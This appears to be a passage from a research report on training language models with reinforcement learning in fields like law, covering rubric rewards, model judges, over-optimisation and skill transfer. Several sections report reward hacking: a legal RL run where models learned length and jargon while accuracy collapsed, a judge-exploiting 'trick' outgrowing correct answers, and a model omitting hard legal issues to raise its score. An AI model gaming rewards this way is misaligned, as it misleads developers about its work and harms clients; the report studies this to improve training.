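| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a clear yes or no | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct when the model gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |

During training, the average reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7, but overall accuracy fell to 7.2%. The fall came entirely from missing answers. The model gave a clear answer to 10.9% of the questions and got 65.7% of those right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered appeared to improve, but this could be chance because only about 35 responses contained an answer.

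The cause may be the limit on response length. The researchers capped responses at 256 tokens and told the model to put its answer at the end. But the reward for length kept rising until about 308 words, more than the limit allows. By the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, and many probably ran out of space before reaching the answer. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet distinguish this from the model learning not to commit to an answer. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help settle the question.

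The experiment shows how quickly a model can separate features that usually occur together in human writing. The same features also influence human graders, so hiring lawyers to grade answers would reduce the problem without removing it. The experiment doesn't show that RL must fail in law, because it used one model, one random seed and a reward designed to ignore correctness. Its questions had known answers, so a developer could have rewarded correct ones.

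Simple checks on citations didn't help either. In a smaller sample, all 12 case names the researchers found after training passed a test of whether they looked real. One, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times, and another resembled a famous Supreme Court case with one party's name cut short. A developer could look up each case in a database and reward only those that exist, but a real case can be irrelevant to the question.

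### Does law lag behind coding?

Scores in law look lower than scores in coding. When Akyürek and colleagues tested 20 models in late 2025, the best scored 0.50 on PRBench's 500 legal tasks, well below the leading systems' scores at the time on a standard software engineering test. The best score on the hardest 250 legal tasks was 0.37, but the researchers had selected those tasks because models did badly on them. Lawyers wrote the grading criteria, and a model, o4-mini, applied them.

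Results graded directly by people are rarer. In a 2025 Polish study that Nagl describes, models wrote three judgments for the exam that qualifies people to sit on the country's public procurement appeals board. The official committee failed all three, giving them between 8 and 37 points out of 100. The scores are strong evidence that those judgments contained serious errors, but three judgments are too few to show much about legal work in general.

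Models also seem to do better on the parts of law that resemble an exam. Most of the strong models in *LexRubric* scored higher on judicial exam questions than on consultations, where clients give longer and more varied accounts of their problems. This would be expected if training favours answers that a machine can check. But GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile on the US bar exam overall and only the 42nd on the essays, and it came out well before o1 and the large increases in RL on checkable problems. Those increases can't explain its gap, which suggests there is a further cause.

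None of these results measures how fast models are improving. Akyürek and colleagues observe that newer models consistently do better on PRBench, but they tested all the models in a single study. Two successive OpenAI models give a rough idea of the pace on the hardest legal tasks. Without web search, o3 scored 0.352 and GPT-5, released about four months later, scored 0.377. With web search, o3 scored slightly higher than GPT-5, at 0.398 to 0.383. Each score comes from a single run, so the differences don't establish whether the models improved or stalled.

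By June 2026, at least two models had scored above 73% on *LexRubric*. The gap between that and the 0.50 on PRBench is not good evidence of rapid progress, because the tests use different questions, legal systems and marking criteria. No published study appears to have had lawyers grade successive models on the same tasks, so there is little direct evidence for or against the claim that law is falling further behind. A fair comparison with coding would need such a study, preferably with lawyers who don't know which model wrote each answer.

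The 2026 results show that a model can do fairly well in law without being built for it. General-purpose frontier models beat most of the specialised legal models in *LexRubric*, partly because many of the specialised models were older and smaller. The best specialised model, LegalOne-8B, reached 65% with only about 8 billion parameters. Broader improvements in training can therefore raise legal scores even while grading legal work remains an unsolved problem.

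## Can model judges and rubrics replace expert graders?

A lawyer who graded 768,000 memos would apply much the same standards to each. If a developer can capture those standards once, a model can apply them to every attempt in a training run. Developers do this with reward models, model judges and rubric rewards.

### Three substitutes for a human grader

A reward model learns from comparisons. People read two answers to the same question and choose the better one, and the developer trains a model to give each answer a number, r. The usual formula for the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

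P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rA − rB)))

A difference of 1 between the two scores corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 3 to a 95% chance. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit people's actual choices as closely as possible. The finished model can then score new answers without further human work. But it gives no reasons for its scores, and they reflect anything the preferred answers had in common, including their length.

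A model judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade answers. It might score an answer from 1 to 10 or choose the better of two. The developer doesn't have to collect human preferences, but the judge has to infer what makes an answer good without them.

With a rubric reward, a model judge checks the answer against a written list of criteria for that particular question. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational testing. The most detailed rubrics they describe break quality down into statements that are simply true or false of an answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give a common formula for turning these verdicts into a reward:

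reward = total weight of the criteria the answer meets / total of the positive weights

Here is an invented rubric for the memo about the employee's two-year ban on working for a competitor. The last criterion has a negative weight because it describes a fault.

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the law of the right state | +10 | Yes | No |
| Weighs the two years against her particular job | +8 | Yes | Yes |
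| Considers what the employer is entitled to protect | +6 | No | Yes |
| Explains what she can safely do next | +4 | Yes | Yes |
| Relies on an overruled case | −7 | Yes | No |
| Total | | 15 | 18 |

The positive weights add up to 28, so memo A earns 15/28, or 0.54, and memo B earns 18/28, or 0.64. The training program would therefore give memo B the higher reward, even though it applies the wrong state's law and could be useless to the client. A rubric makes the experts' standards explicit, but someone still has to choose the criteria and weights well.

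### What rubric rewards have achieved

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) brought this method to wide attention with *Rubrics as Rewards*. They used GRPO to train models on open-ended questions in medicine and science, with a separate rubric for each question. Their main baseline used a model judge that marked answers without a rubric. The best rubric method beat this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench, which tests health conversations using rubrics written by doctors, and by up to 7% on GPQA Diamond. These are relative gains, so 31% would turn a score of 0.25 into 0.33. The smaller gain may be more reassuring, because GPQA has an answer key and a model can't raise its score there by pleasing a judge.

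Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, applied the same training method and rubrics to a 4-billion-parameter model. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on which of five judges did the grading. The difference between the scores with the best and worst judges was about as large as the gain with the worst judge.

Later work has focused on weaknesses in the method, beginning with the rubrics themselves. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 350 difficult pairs of answers. It chose the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric. With rubrics that a model had written from the question alone, it did so 42.9% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

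Their remedy starts from eight sample answers to the question. If more than two of them meet a criterion, a model splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that most answers meet does little to distinguish them. The method then discards duplicates and any criterion that favours a weak model's answers over a strong model's. GPT-4o's accuracy with the resulting rubrics was 73.3%. In training, the refined rubrics raised a small model's reward by up to 160%, compared with 10 to 20% for earlier rubric methods. A higher reward alone is weak evidence of improvement, because training maximises it directly, but the trained models also improved on two separate tests.

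A longer list isn't necessarily better, because criteria often share the same errors. The researchers' analysis implies that m equally good criteria whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, twenty criteria are worth about four independent ones, and no number of criteria is worth more than five. So the method gives less weight to criteria that overlap. Discarding criteria that favour the weaker model also has a limit, because it assumes that the stronger model's answers are better. It can't help much if the strongest model available makes a mistake that a weaker one avoids.

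In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to make the scoring harder to exploit. They use a model judge only for criteria that a program can't check. For the others, a model finds the relevant value in the answer, such as a date, and a program compares it with the correct one. The model isn't shown the correct value, because it might copy that value and give the answer credit for something it didn't contain. Some criteria are essential, and an answer that fails any of them gets no reward. If applying the right state's law were essential, memo B would score zero and memo A would win.

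Yu and colleagues tested the method on questions about images. Across 15 tests, it raised their model's average score by up to 4.7 points over the untrained version, and by 0.8 to 1.7 points over ordinary training with verifiable rewards. In legal work, a program could check deadlines and whether cited cases exist, so that a model would grade only the criteria that need judgement.

Other researchers have tried to reduce expert labour. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) asked experts to grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria and checked the resulting scores against human grades before training began. Grading 100 legal memos at 20 minutes each would take about 33 hours, compared with 256,000 hours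 to grade a whole training run by hand.

The finished reward combined the rubric with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer. It gave different scores within 44% of the groups of attempts at the same question, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward, so the model could learn from far more groups. Search results improved by up to 6 or 7%, depending on the measure. Bansal and colleagues, who work for the investment company Vanguard, had financial services in mind, but they trained and tested on general questions with known answers. Their results don't show that 100 expert grades are enough in a field without an answer key.

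Training with the most accurate judge doesn't always produce the best model. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that gave each criterion a true-or-false verdict with judges that scored it from 0 to 10. For one judge, the scores agreed with three stronger models' verdicts less often than the true-or-false verdicts did in all four settings. But training on the scores produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. Scores can separate answers that would tie under true-or-false verdicts, so the model can learn from more groups of attempts.

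### Why a judge's errors matter more in training

Suppose 5% of a model's answers to hard legal questions are right, and a model judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 45 of the 50 right ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so 95 of the 140 rewarded answers, or 68%, are wrong.

This judge's errors do limited damage when a developer uses it only for testing. It scores this model at 14% and a model that is right 10% of the time at 18%. Both scores are too high, but they rank the models correctly, and a developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct the scores.

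The effect on training depends on which wrong answers the judge accepts. Random errors mostly slow learning down, as they do with a faulty checker in mathematics. But the 10% may all come from one kind of wrong answer that always passes, such as a confident memo that cites real but irrelevant cases. A simple model of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by e^(at), where a is the proportion of such answers that the judge accepts and t is the amount of training. It then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

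| Amount of training, t | Right answers if errors are random | Right answers if one trick always passes | Answers the judge accepts, with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 14% |
| 2 | 21% | 16% | 52% |
| 4 | 56% | 23% | 87% |
| 10 | 99% | 16% | 98% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 7% | 99% |

The judge starts with the same error rates in both cases. When one trick always passes, the share of right answers rises to about 23% and then falls, while the judge's scores keep improving. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Someone who saw only the judge's scores would have no reason to stop training. Training eventually favours the trick because it passes every time, while a right answer passes only 90% of the time.

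Real judges do have shared preferences of this kind. Many favour longer answers, and some favour whichever answer comes first, so careful researchers show them each pair in both orders. Liu and colleagues measured how training on rubric scores changed the length of answers to 1,000 HealthBench questions, with a limit of about 4,000 characters:

| Judge used in training | HealthBench score | Answers that reached the limit |
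|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.266 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.310 | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.296 | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.317 | 76.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.208 | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, with a penalty for length | 0.314 | 0.2% |

Every run used the same rubrics, so the differences come from the judges. The model trained with gpt-oss-120b as the judge did worse than the untrained model, partly because the length limit cut its answers short. On the full test, which allowed much longer answers, training with any of the five judges led to some improvement. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, a simple length penalty removed nearly all the overlong answers and slightly raised the score, so the extra text had not helped.

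Using several judges can also help if the developer makes use of their disagreements. When Liu and colleagues averaged the ratings of two judges, the trained model scored 0.307 on HealthBench, less than with the better judge alone. The score rose to 0.347 when they stopped the model from learning from the roughly 5% of attempts on which the judges disagreed most. Their best combination, which also gave more weight to a judge when it was more certain of its rating, reached 0.364. GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so models trained with that judge may have had an advantage. On GPQA, the improvement over the best single judge was much smaller, from 0.406 to 0.412. A panel can't remove an error that all its members share, because they don't disagree about it.

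### Legal issue trees

The most direct test of rubric rewards in law uses LEGIT, a collection of 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn each judgment into a tree, with the claimant's request at the top and the issues the court had to decide before ruling on it below. In one case, a family claims on an insurance policy after a death, and the court has to decide whether the death was an accident, which depends on whether it was sudden, fortuitous and external.

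The model being tested reads the facts and the claim, predicts the court's order and explains its reasoning. Its answer can earn up to 10 points:

- 5 points for the correct final order
- 2 points for coverage, divided equally among the issues in the tree
- 3 points for reaching the court's conclusion on those issues, divided in the same way

The court's own reasoning supplies the rubric, so nobody has to write one by hand. Two groups of lawyers graded answers to 44 cases with these rubrics, and their agreement was 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is much higher than in most studies of legal grading, probably because the lawyers only had to compare each answer with what the court had decided. The grading took them under 13 hours in total, or about nine minutes per answer. Agreement with the lawyers ranged from 0.62 to 0.74 for the best commercial models and was only 0.20 for a small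 open model. The model judges were usually too lenient, accepting legal concepts that only resembled the right ones.

Lee and colleagues then used GRPO to train Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters. The larger Gemma-3-27B was the judge during training. They used a different judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, for the final test so the model couldn't score well just by suiting the judge it had trained with.

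| Model | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B before training | 4.02 |
| Trained on the final order alone | 4.31 |
| Trained on the full rubric | 4.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B, the training judge | 4.82 |

The model trained on the full rubric also predicted the final order better than the model trained only to predict it, so in this experiment rewarding the reasoning worked better than rewarding the answer. But the researchers ran each version only once, and training with the full rubric took more than twice as long.

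The trained model also raised fewer of the relevant issues than it did before training. Lee and colleagues think it learned to avoid difficult issues because a mistake on one can lead to the wrong final order. The scoring can reward this. In a typical case with seven issues, raising an issue earns 2/7 of a point even if the conclusion is wrong, while a correct final order earns 5 points. If raising the issue lowers the chance of a correct order by more than about 6 percentage points, the model scores higher by leaving it out, even though a client would usually want to know about it.

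LEGIT also leaves out much of what makes law hard to grade. It excludes cases in which the order depends on the judge's discretion, including claims for damages. Its results therefore show that rubrics can improve legal reasoning when a court has already supplied the answer, but they don't show that rubrics work for questions such as whether two years is reasonable.

### How well judges match people on legal work

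*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests model judges on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, where one answer in each pair is better. The answers came from about 30 models. Legal annotators wrote the rubrics, and programs or a model applied them. A person then checked each pair, and the researchers kept it only if the human and automatic verdicts agreed. A judge that guessed would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of the best judge, Claude Opus 4.7, with and without a reference answer.

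| Type of task | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal knowledge | 91.8% | 94.9% |
| Understanding documents | 81.4% | 90.1% |
| Analysis of facts and evidence | 87.0% | 89.0% |
| Predicting decisions | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Legal writing | 82.7% | 85.5% |
| All tasks | 86.9% | 91.8% |

Two people who independently judged a sample of pairs agreed on 79% of them, or 84% excluding ties. But this doesn't show that the best model judge is better than a lawyer, because the researchers had removed the pairs on which the human and automatic verdicts differed and had required a clear gap in quality between the two answers. In a real training run, many attempts at the same question are nearly equal, which makes them harder to rank.

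Reference answers help most where the task has a definite answer, such as predicting a sentence. They help less with legal writing, where two of the five judges tested became less accurate when given a reference answer. Asking the judge to write its own rubric first didn't reliably help either. It lowered accuracy by about one point for Claude and by nearly nine for another model, Kimi K2.5. Huang and colleagues suggest that such rubrics tend to list general qualities, such as clarity, and miss the particular legal issue.

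Training a model to judge legal answers is also difficult. Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 39,000 pairs of legal answers. Training it to write out its judgements raised its accuracy from 75.7% to 79.0%, but training it to produce only a score lowered its accuracy to 73.0%. Without this training, the model reached 82.3% when given a reference answer.

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had more success with a narrower task: training reward models to favour answers that the supplied legal sources support, and to favour declining to answer when the sources are insufficient. Their test, also called *LegalRewardBench*, used questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. An 8-billion-parameter model chose the better response 59.3% of the time. Training on legal examples raised this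 only to 61.9%, partly because the better and worse responses differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths and added general examples, accuracy reached 84.9%.

The trained model also improved on American housing law, from 54% to 70%, so part of what it learned wasn't specific to Victoria. Its score on American bar exam questions rose only from 56% to 61%, which could be chance. Model judges supplied the labels for the Victorian test, and no lawyers have validated those labels. Franzone and colleagues haven't used their reward models to train a model that answers legal questions.

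### Is grading easier than answering?

Optimists argue that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, so each generation of models can help train a better one. Results from Huang and colleagues partly support this. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, accuracy as a judge rose from 55% with 0.6 billion parameters to 76% with 8 billion and 82% with 235 billion. Better judges also chose better answers. On legal questions, a small model's average score was 51.0 with one attempt and 54.3 when Claude Opus 4.5 picked the best of four.

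But models that answer questions well don't always judge answers well. LegalOne-8B, which does well on legal questions for its size, was slightly less accurate as a judge than a general model of similar size. When judging legal writing, it did little better than guessing. In the LEGIT study, larger models were sometimes more lenient than smaller versions from the same company, and so agreed less with the lawyers.

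The LEGIT results also leave open whether a model can become much better than its judge. Gemma-3-4B finished just below the level of the model that graded it, as one would expect if the judge set a ceiling. However, the judge was given the court's conclusions, so it didn't need to solve the cases itself. The training run was also short, so other limits could explain the result. A model judge can probably grade work it couldn't have produced when a court or an expert has already answered the question. On a new question, it has no such answer to consult, and the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use as a judge.

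If the judge sets a ceiling, improving the judge can raise it, but the judge's average accuracy may not show by how much. In the earlier example, suppose a new judge accepts the trick 80% of the time instead of every time. It now accepts 8% of the original model's wrong answers instead of 10%, which would hardly show in a benchmark. But right answers now pass more often than the trick, and after the longest training in the table they make up 80% of the total instead of 7%. Experts might therefore contribute more by looking for bad answers that a judge reliably accepts than by grading ordinary ones. They would have to keep looking as training continued, because the model may find new tricks once the old ones stop working.

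## Do skills trained in mathematics and code carry over to other work?

Fields such as law may not need their own graders if a model that learns to reason in mathematics and code also reasons better about everything else. Researchers call this transfer. If every 10-point gain in coding brought a 5-point gain in legal work, legal work would improve half as fast as coding without lawyers grading any answers. If nothing transferred, developers would have to build tasks and graders for law, management and every other field, and progress could stall in the fields where they hadn't.

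### Training on mathematics alone

Researchers can check for transfer by training a model on one subject and testing it on others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba. They trained one copy with RL on mathematics problems with known answers, and another to imitate a larger model's correct solutions to the same problems.

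RL and imitation both made the model much better at mathematics. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 13% to 56% with RL and to 52% with imitation. On other tasks, the two methods had very different effects. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, RL raised the score from 30% to 41%, while imitation lowered it to 22%. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, RL left the score at about 70%, while imitation lowered it to 42%.

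RL trains a model on its own attempts, whereas imitation trains it to write more like another model. Huan and colleagues found that RL changed the model's token probabilities much less than imitation did, which may be why RL did less damage to its other skills.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B on mathematics problems from the same collection. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost after RL on mathematics alone.

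| Test | Qwen, 2025 study | Qwen, 2026 study | Gemma, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | +42.7 | +18.8 | +2.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +10.9 | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | +15.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +54.7 | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| HEAD-QA (healthcare exams) | +2.6 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | +0.8 | −6.6 | −1.2 |

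The largest gain, on planning, is probably mostly an artefact. Qwen scored 10.7% on ACPBench before RL in the first study and 54.3% in the second, but about 66% after RL in both. The first study may have marked many of the model's pre-RL answers wrong because of their format. Gemma's results are weak evidence against transfer, because it improved so little in mathematics that it had little to carry over.

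Imitation again hurt performance more than RL did on most tests in the second study, but it raised Qwen's score in advanced science to 56%, compared with 47% after RL.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to construct mathematical counterexamples and then tested it on other mathematics. On school-level word problems, the model scored 83% before training, 82% after imitation training and 88% after RL was added. The untrained model already formatted its answers to these problems correctly, so the gain is more likely to come from better reasoning than from better formatting. This is good evidence of transfer, but only from one kind of mathematics to another.

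### Law, finance and medicine

Mathematics and code seem to help each other, though not equally. In *Falcon-H1R* (2026), RL on mathematics alone raised a model's programming score from 64.6 to 68.6, while RL on code alone barely changed its mathematics score. But in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training a model to reason about code improved its average mathematics score by up to 5.3 points.

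Evidence that these skills carry over to the professions is much weaker. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models before and after RL, using tests that included law, finance and medicine. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 points on questions that depend on specialist knowledge.

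The researchers also trained copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems from a single field. Copies trained on mathematics or code got worse on the knowledge questions. A copy trained on other knowledge questions also got worse on them, although it improved in mathematics. Hu and colleagues suggest that the subjects covered by the knowledge questions lack a common pattern of reasoning, so training in one may not help with another.

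Some of the scores are implausibly low. One model trained on finance scored 1.3% on PubMedQA, down from 3.3% before training. The answer to each question on that test is yes, no or maybe, so random guessing would score about 33%. The marking program probably couldn't read many of the answers. The controlled experiment also used a very small model, which may have lacked the knowledge of law or medicine needed for better reasoning to help.

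Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, suggest that transfer depends on pre-training. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one of six fields at a time. The models got better at mathematics, code and science even when trained on another field. They got meaningfully better at solving logic puzzles, predicting a program's output and answering questions about tables only when trained on those tasks. The researchers attribute this difference to the models having seen far more mathematics, code and science in pre-training.

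If that is right, law should benefit somewhat, because web text includes plenty of statutes and published judgments. It includes much less advice to clients, because lawyers keep that confidential. Transfer might therefore help a model more with explaining legal rules than with advising people.

### Strategies transfer more easily than skills

Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after RL. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. On one programming question, for example, the original model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained one usually used a faster search.

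They explain this with a mathematical model in which RL favours the strategies that worked on similar training problems. In the simplest case, it removes the other strategies and keeps the favoured ones in their original proportions. Suppose a model uses strategy A for 50% of its attempts at legal questions, B for 30% and C for 20%, and that RL on mathematics favours A and B. After training, it uses A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%. Its success rate rises from 30% to 37.5% on a legal question where only B works, but falls from 20% to zero on one where only C works.

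A model can choose a good strategy and still fail to carry it out. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) compares models trained on different sets of artificial tasks and tested on mathematics. The model trained on a mixture of tasks learned a general preference for working out the structure of a problem, which helped on most of the harder tests. But models still needed training in the subject itself to carry out the steps reliably. By analogy, RL on mathematics might teach a model to divide the memo about the employee's contract into separate issues and check each one, but it wouldn't teach the model how courts in her state treat a two-year ban.

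### Comparing models with professionals

All these experiments used small models, and most of their tests had fixed answers. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test, measures how finished systems do on realistic office work. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, some from large law firms, based the tasks on their own work. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average, and might involve preparing a legal brief, a sales forecast or a set of slides.

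For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each model did every task three times, and three experts judged each attempt. Each comparison took just over an hour, so judging one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time, which is too long for developers to use this method to grade a model's work during RL. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

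Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, did best: the experts rated its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that the win rate of OpenAI's models rose from roughly 10% to 35% in a year. The best models usually beat the professionals at software development, but did less well in many occupations that depend on long relationships or on working out what a client wants.

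OpenAI now uses a follow-up, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI ran this test itself, and the gain can't be added to the original GDPval scores.

Rising scores show progress outside mathematics and code, but they don't establish that skills transferred from those fields. IBTimes UK also reports that OpenAI trained the new model to follow professionals' templates for slides, spreadsheets and documents, which is direct training for the kind of work GDPval tests. Better pre-training could raise the score too. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 points without further training, by telling it to check its work and layout more carefully. To measure transfer, a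 developer would have to train two copies of a model, one with office tasks and one without, and have professionals compare their work.

GDPval also gives the model everything it needs at the start. By contrast, GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, has a private equity task that makes the model search about 2,000 files for the facts of a deal, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed only 12% of GDPx tasks. Every model scored zero in law, and only one scored above zero in finance.

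Poor transfer of skills from coding to law would explain this, but the other results make that reading less certain. GDPx weights its 11 fields equally, which implies that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged about 15% in the nine fields other than law and finance. The test is very hard in almost every field. Safety filters also lowered some scores in security, biology and alignment. The tasks came from 14 companies that sell training data to AI developers and benefit if the results suggest that models need more of it.

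### Depth without breadth

Ord argues that RL gives a model depth in the tasks it trains on but little breadth, because a pass-or-fail score contains so little information. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts during RL, and the scores contained at most one bit each, or less than a megabyte in total. Ord estimates that pre-training provides 3 bits per token, so training on 15 trillion tokens provides more than 8 million times as much information. This view fits Epoch AI's finding that progress has sped up mainly in mathematics and programming.

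However, a few bits can change a habit that applies to almost any task. Choosing one of eight general strategies takes only three bits, and a habit such as checking each step could help in law as well as in mathematics. Ord's argument is stronger for knowledge and specialist skills. A model can't learn the contract law of 50 states from a few million pass-or-fail scores on mathematics problems, so it has to get that knowledge from pre-training, documents it reads while working or training in law.

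### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* draws a similar conclusion from the fact that developers buy training environments to teach models tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People don't have to practice with every program in advance, because they can learn a new one at work. Patel infers that developers expect their models to remain poor at learning on the job.

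Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel argues that it isn't worth building a training programme for one laboratory's slides and then another for its next small task. Most jobs include many tasks like this, and they change from day to day.

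Patel considers two replies. One is that teaching a skill once during training is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it at work. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people who make this argument underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. The other is that current methods only have to produce an automated AI researcher, which could then work out how models should learn from experience. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has occupied people for decades. He adds that developers wouldn't need to teach slide-making if they only wanted to automate research.

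Developers' spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. Office customers will pay for better slides now, so a company could reasonably train its models to make them even if it expected those models to learn on the job within a few years. It would also do so if skills transferred only partly. OpenAI's template training shows that companies were still doing this in 2026, but it doesn't show why.

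Transfer is also different from learning on the job, which means getting better during use, for instance by keeping notes on what a client corrected last time. The two abilities could develop separately, and researchers have begun to train for the second directly. *Connect the Dots* (2026) describes training a small Qwen model with RL on sequences of four related tasks, where what it learned in earlier tasks could help it in later ones. The training also helped on sequences of eight tasks and, to some degree, on kinds of task the model hadn't trained on. The researchers call these results preliminary, and the tasks were simple games and simulations.

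Patel himself expects developers to introduce early forms of such learning and improve them gradually, and he thinks reaching a human level may take another 5 to 10 years.

### Can wide coverage produce general ability?

A reader commenting on Patel's essay suggests that training in enough varied RL environments could give agents general skills, much as pre-training gave language models common sense. Early language models learned facts and writing styles from text about nearly everything, without being taught each one separately, and could then handle questions that weren't in that text. A model trained in thousands of different environments might similarly learn how to explore an unfamiliar one, take notes and correct its mistakes.

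Small experiments give this idea some support. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen on 48,000 mathematics problems, with and without 5,000 added coding problems. After the same number of training steps, Qwen scored 46% on AIME with the coding problems and 33% without them, and its planning scores were 72% and 66%. But its score for following instructions fell slightly more with the coding problems than without them. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 artificial problems of four kinds did better on external mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real programming problems.

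*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that agents need environments with different rules, not just more tasks under the same rules. Current agents often fail badly when the rules change. For example, training on a thousand spreadsheet tasks might make a model excellent with spreadsheets without preparing it for an unfamiliar accounting system.

The comparison with pre-training is also weaker in practice because people had already written the text for pre-training, whereas developers have to build and check each environment. The same commenter suggests that AI systems could take over this work by noticing which skills customers need, building environments for them and training on the results. They might need 1,000 times as much experience as a person, but tens of thousands of copies could collect it at once, so they could still learn a new job faster than a person.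 That would work best for tasks that the copies can repeat and score. The commenter gives winning a war as an exception, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. A company deciding on a merger has a similar problem, since it can't try the merger several ways and compare the results.

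## What else could keep progress going?

If gains from pre-training and reinforcement learning both start to shrink, progress will keep its pace only if another source of improvement is already growing. If the replacement came late, progress would noticeably slow, because growth on an S-curve can fall quickly. In the earlier example, where the curve first doubles every 4 months, growth falls from half its original rate to a fifth in 8 months. Longer reasoning is one possible replacement, but users pay for it with every question. Learning on the job is another, but it is still at an early stage. Developers can also look for better algorithms, use AI to do AI research, or buy more chips.

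### The same ability for less compute

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. If a new method matches last year's model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. The developer can then spend less or train a better model for the same price. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2's pre-training loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

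They also collect other researchers' estimates:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5 times |
| Pre-training, frontier-sized models | 2.5 times |
| Pre-training, an earlier estimate from 2024 | 3 times |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10 times |

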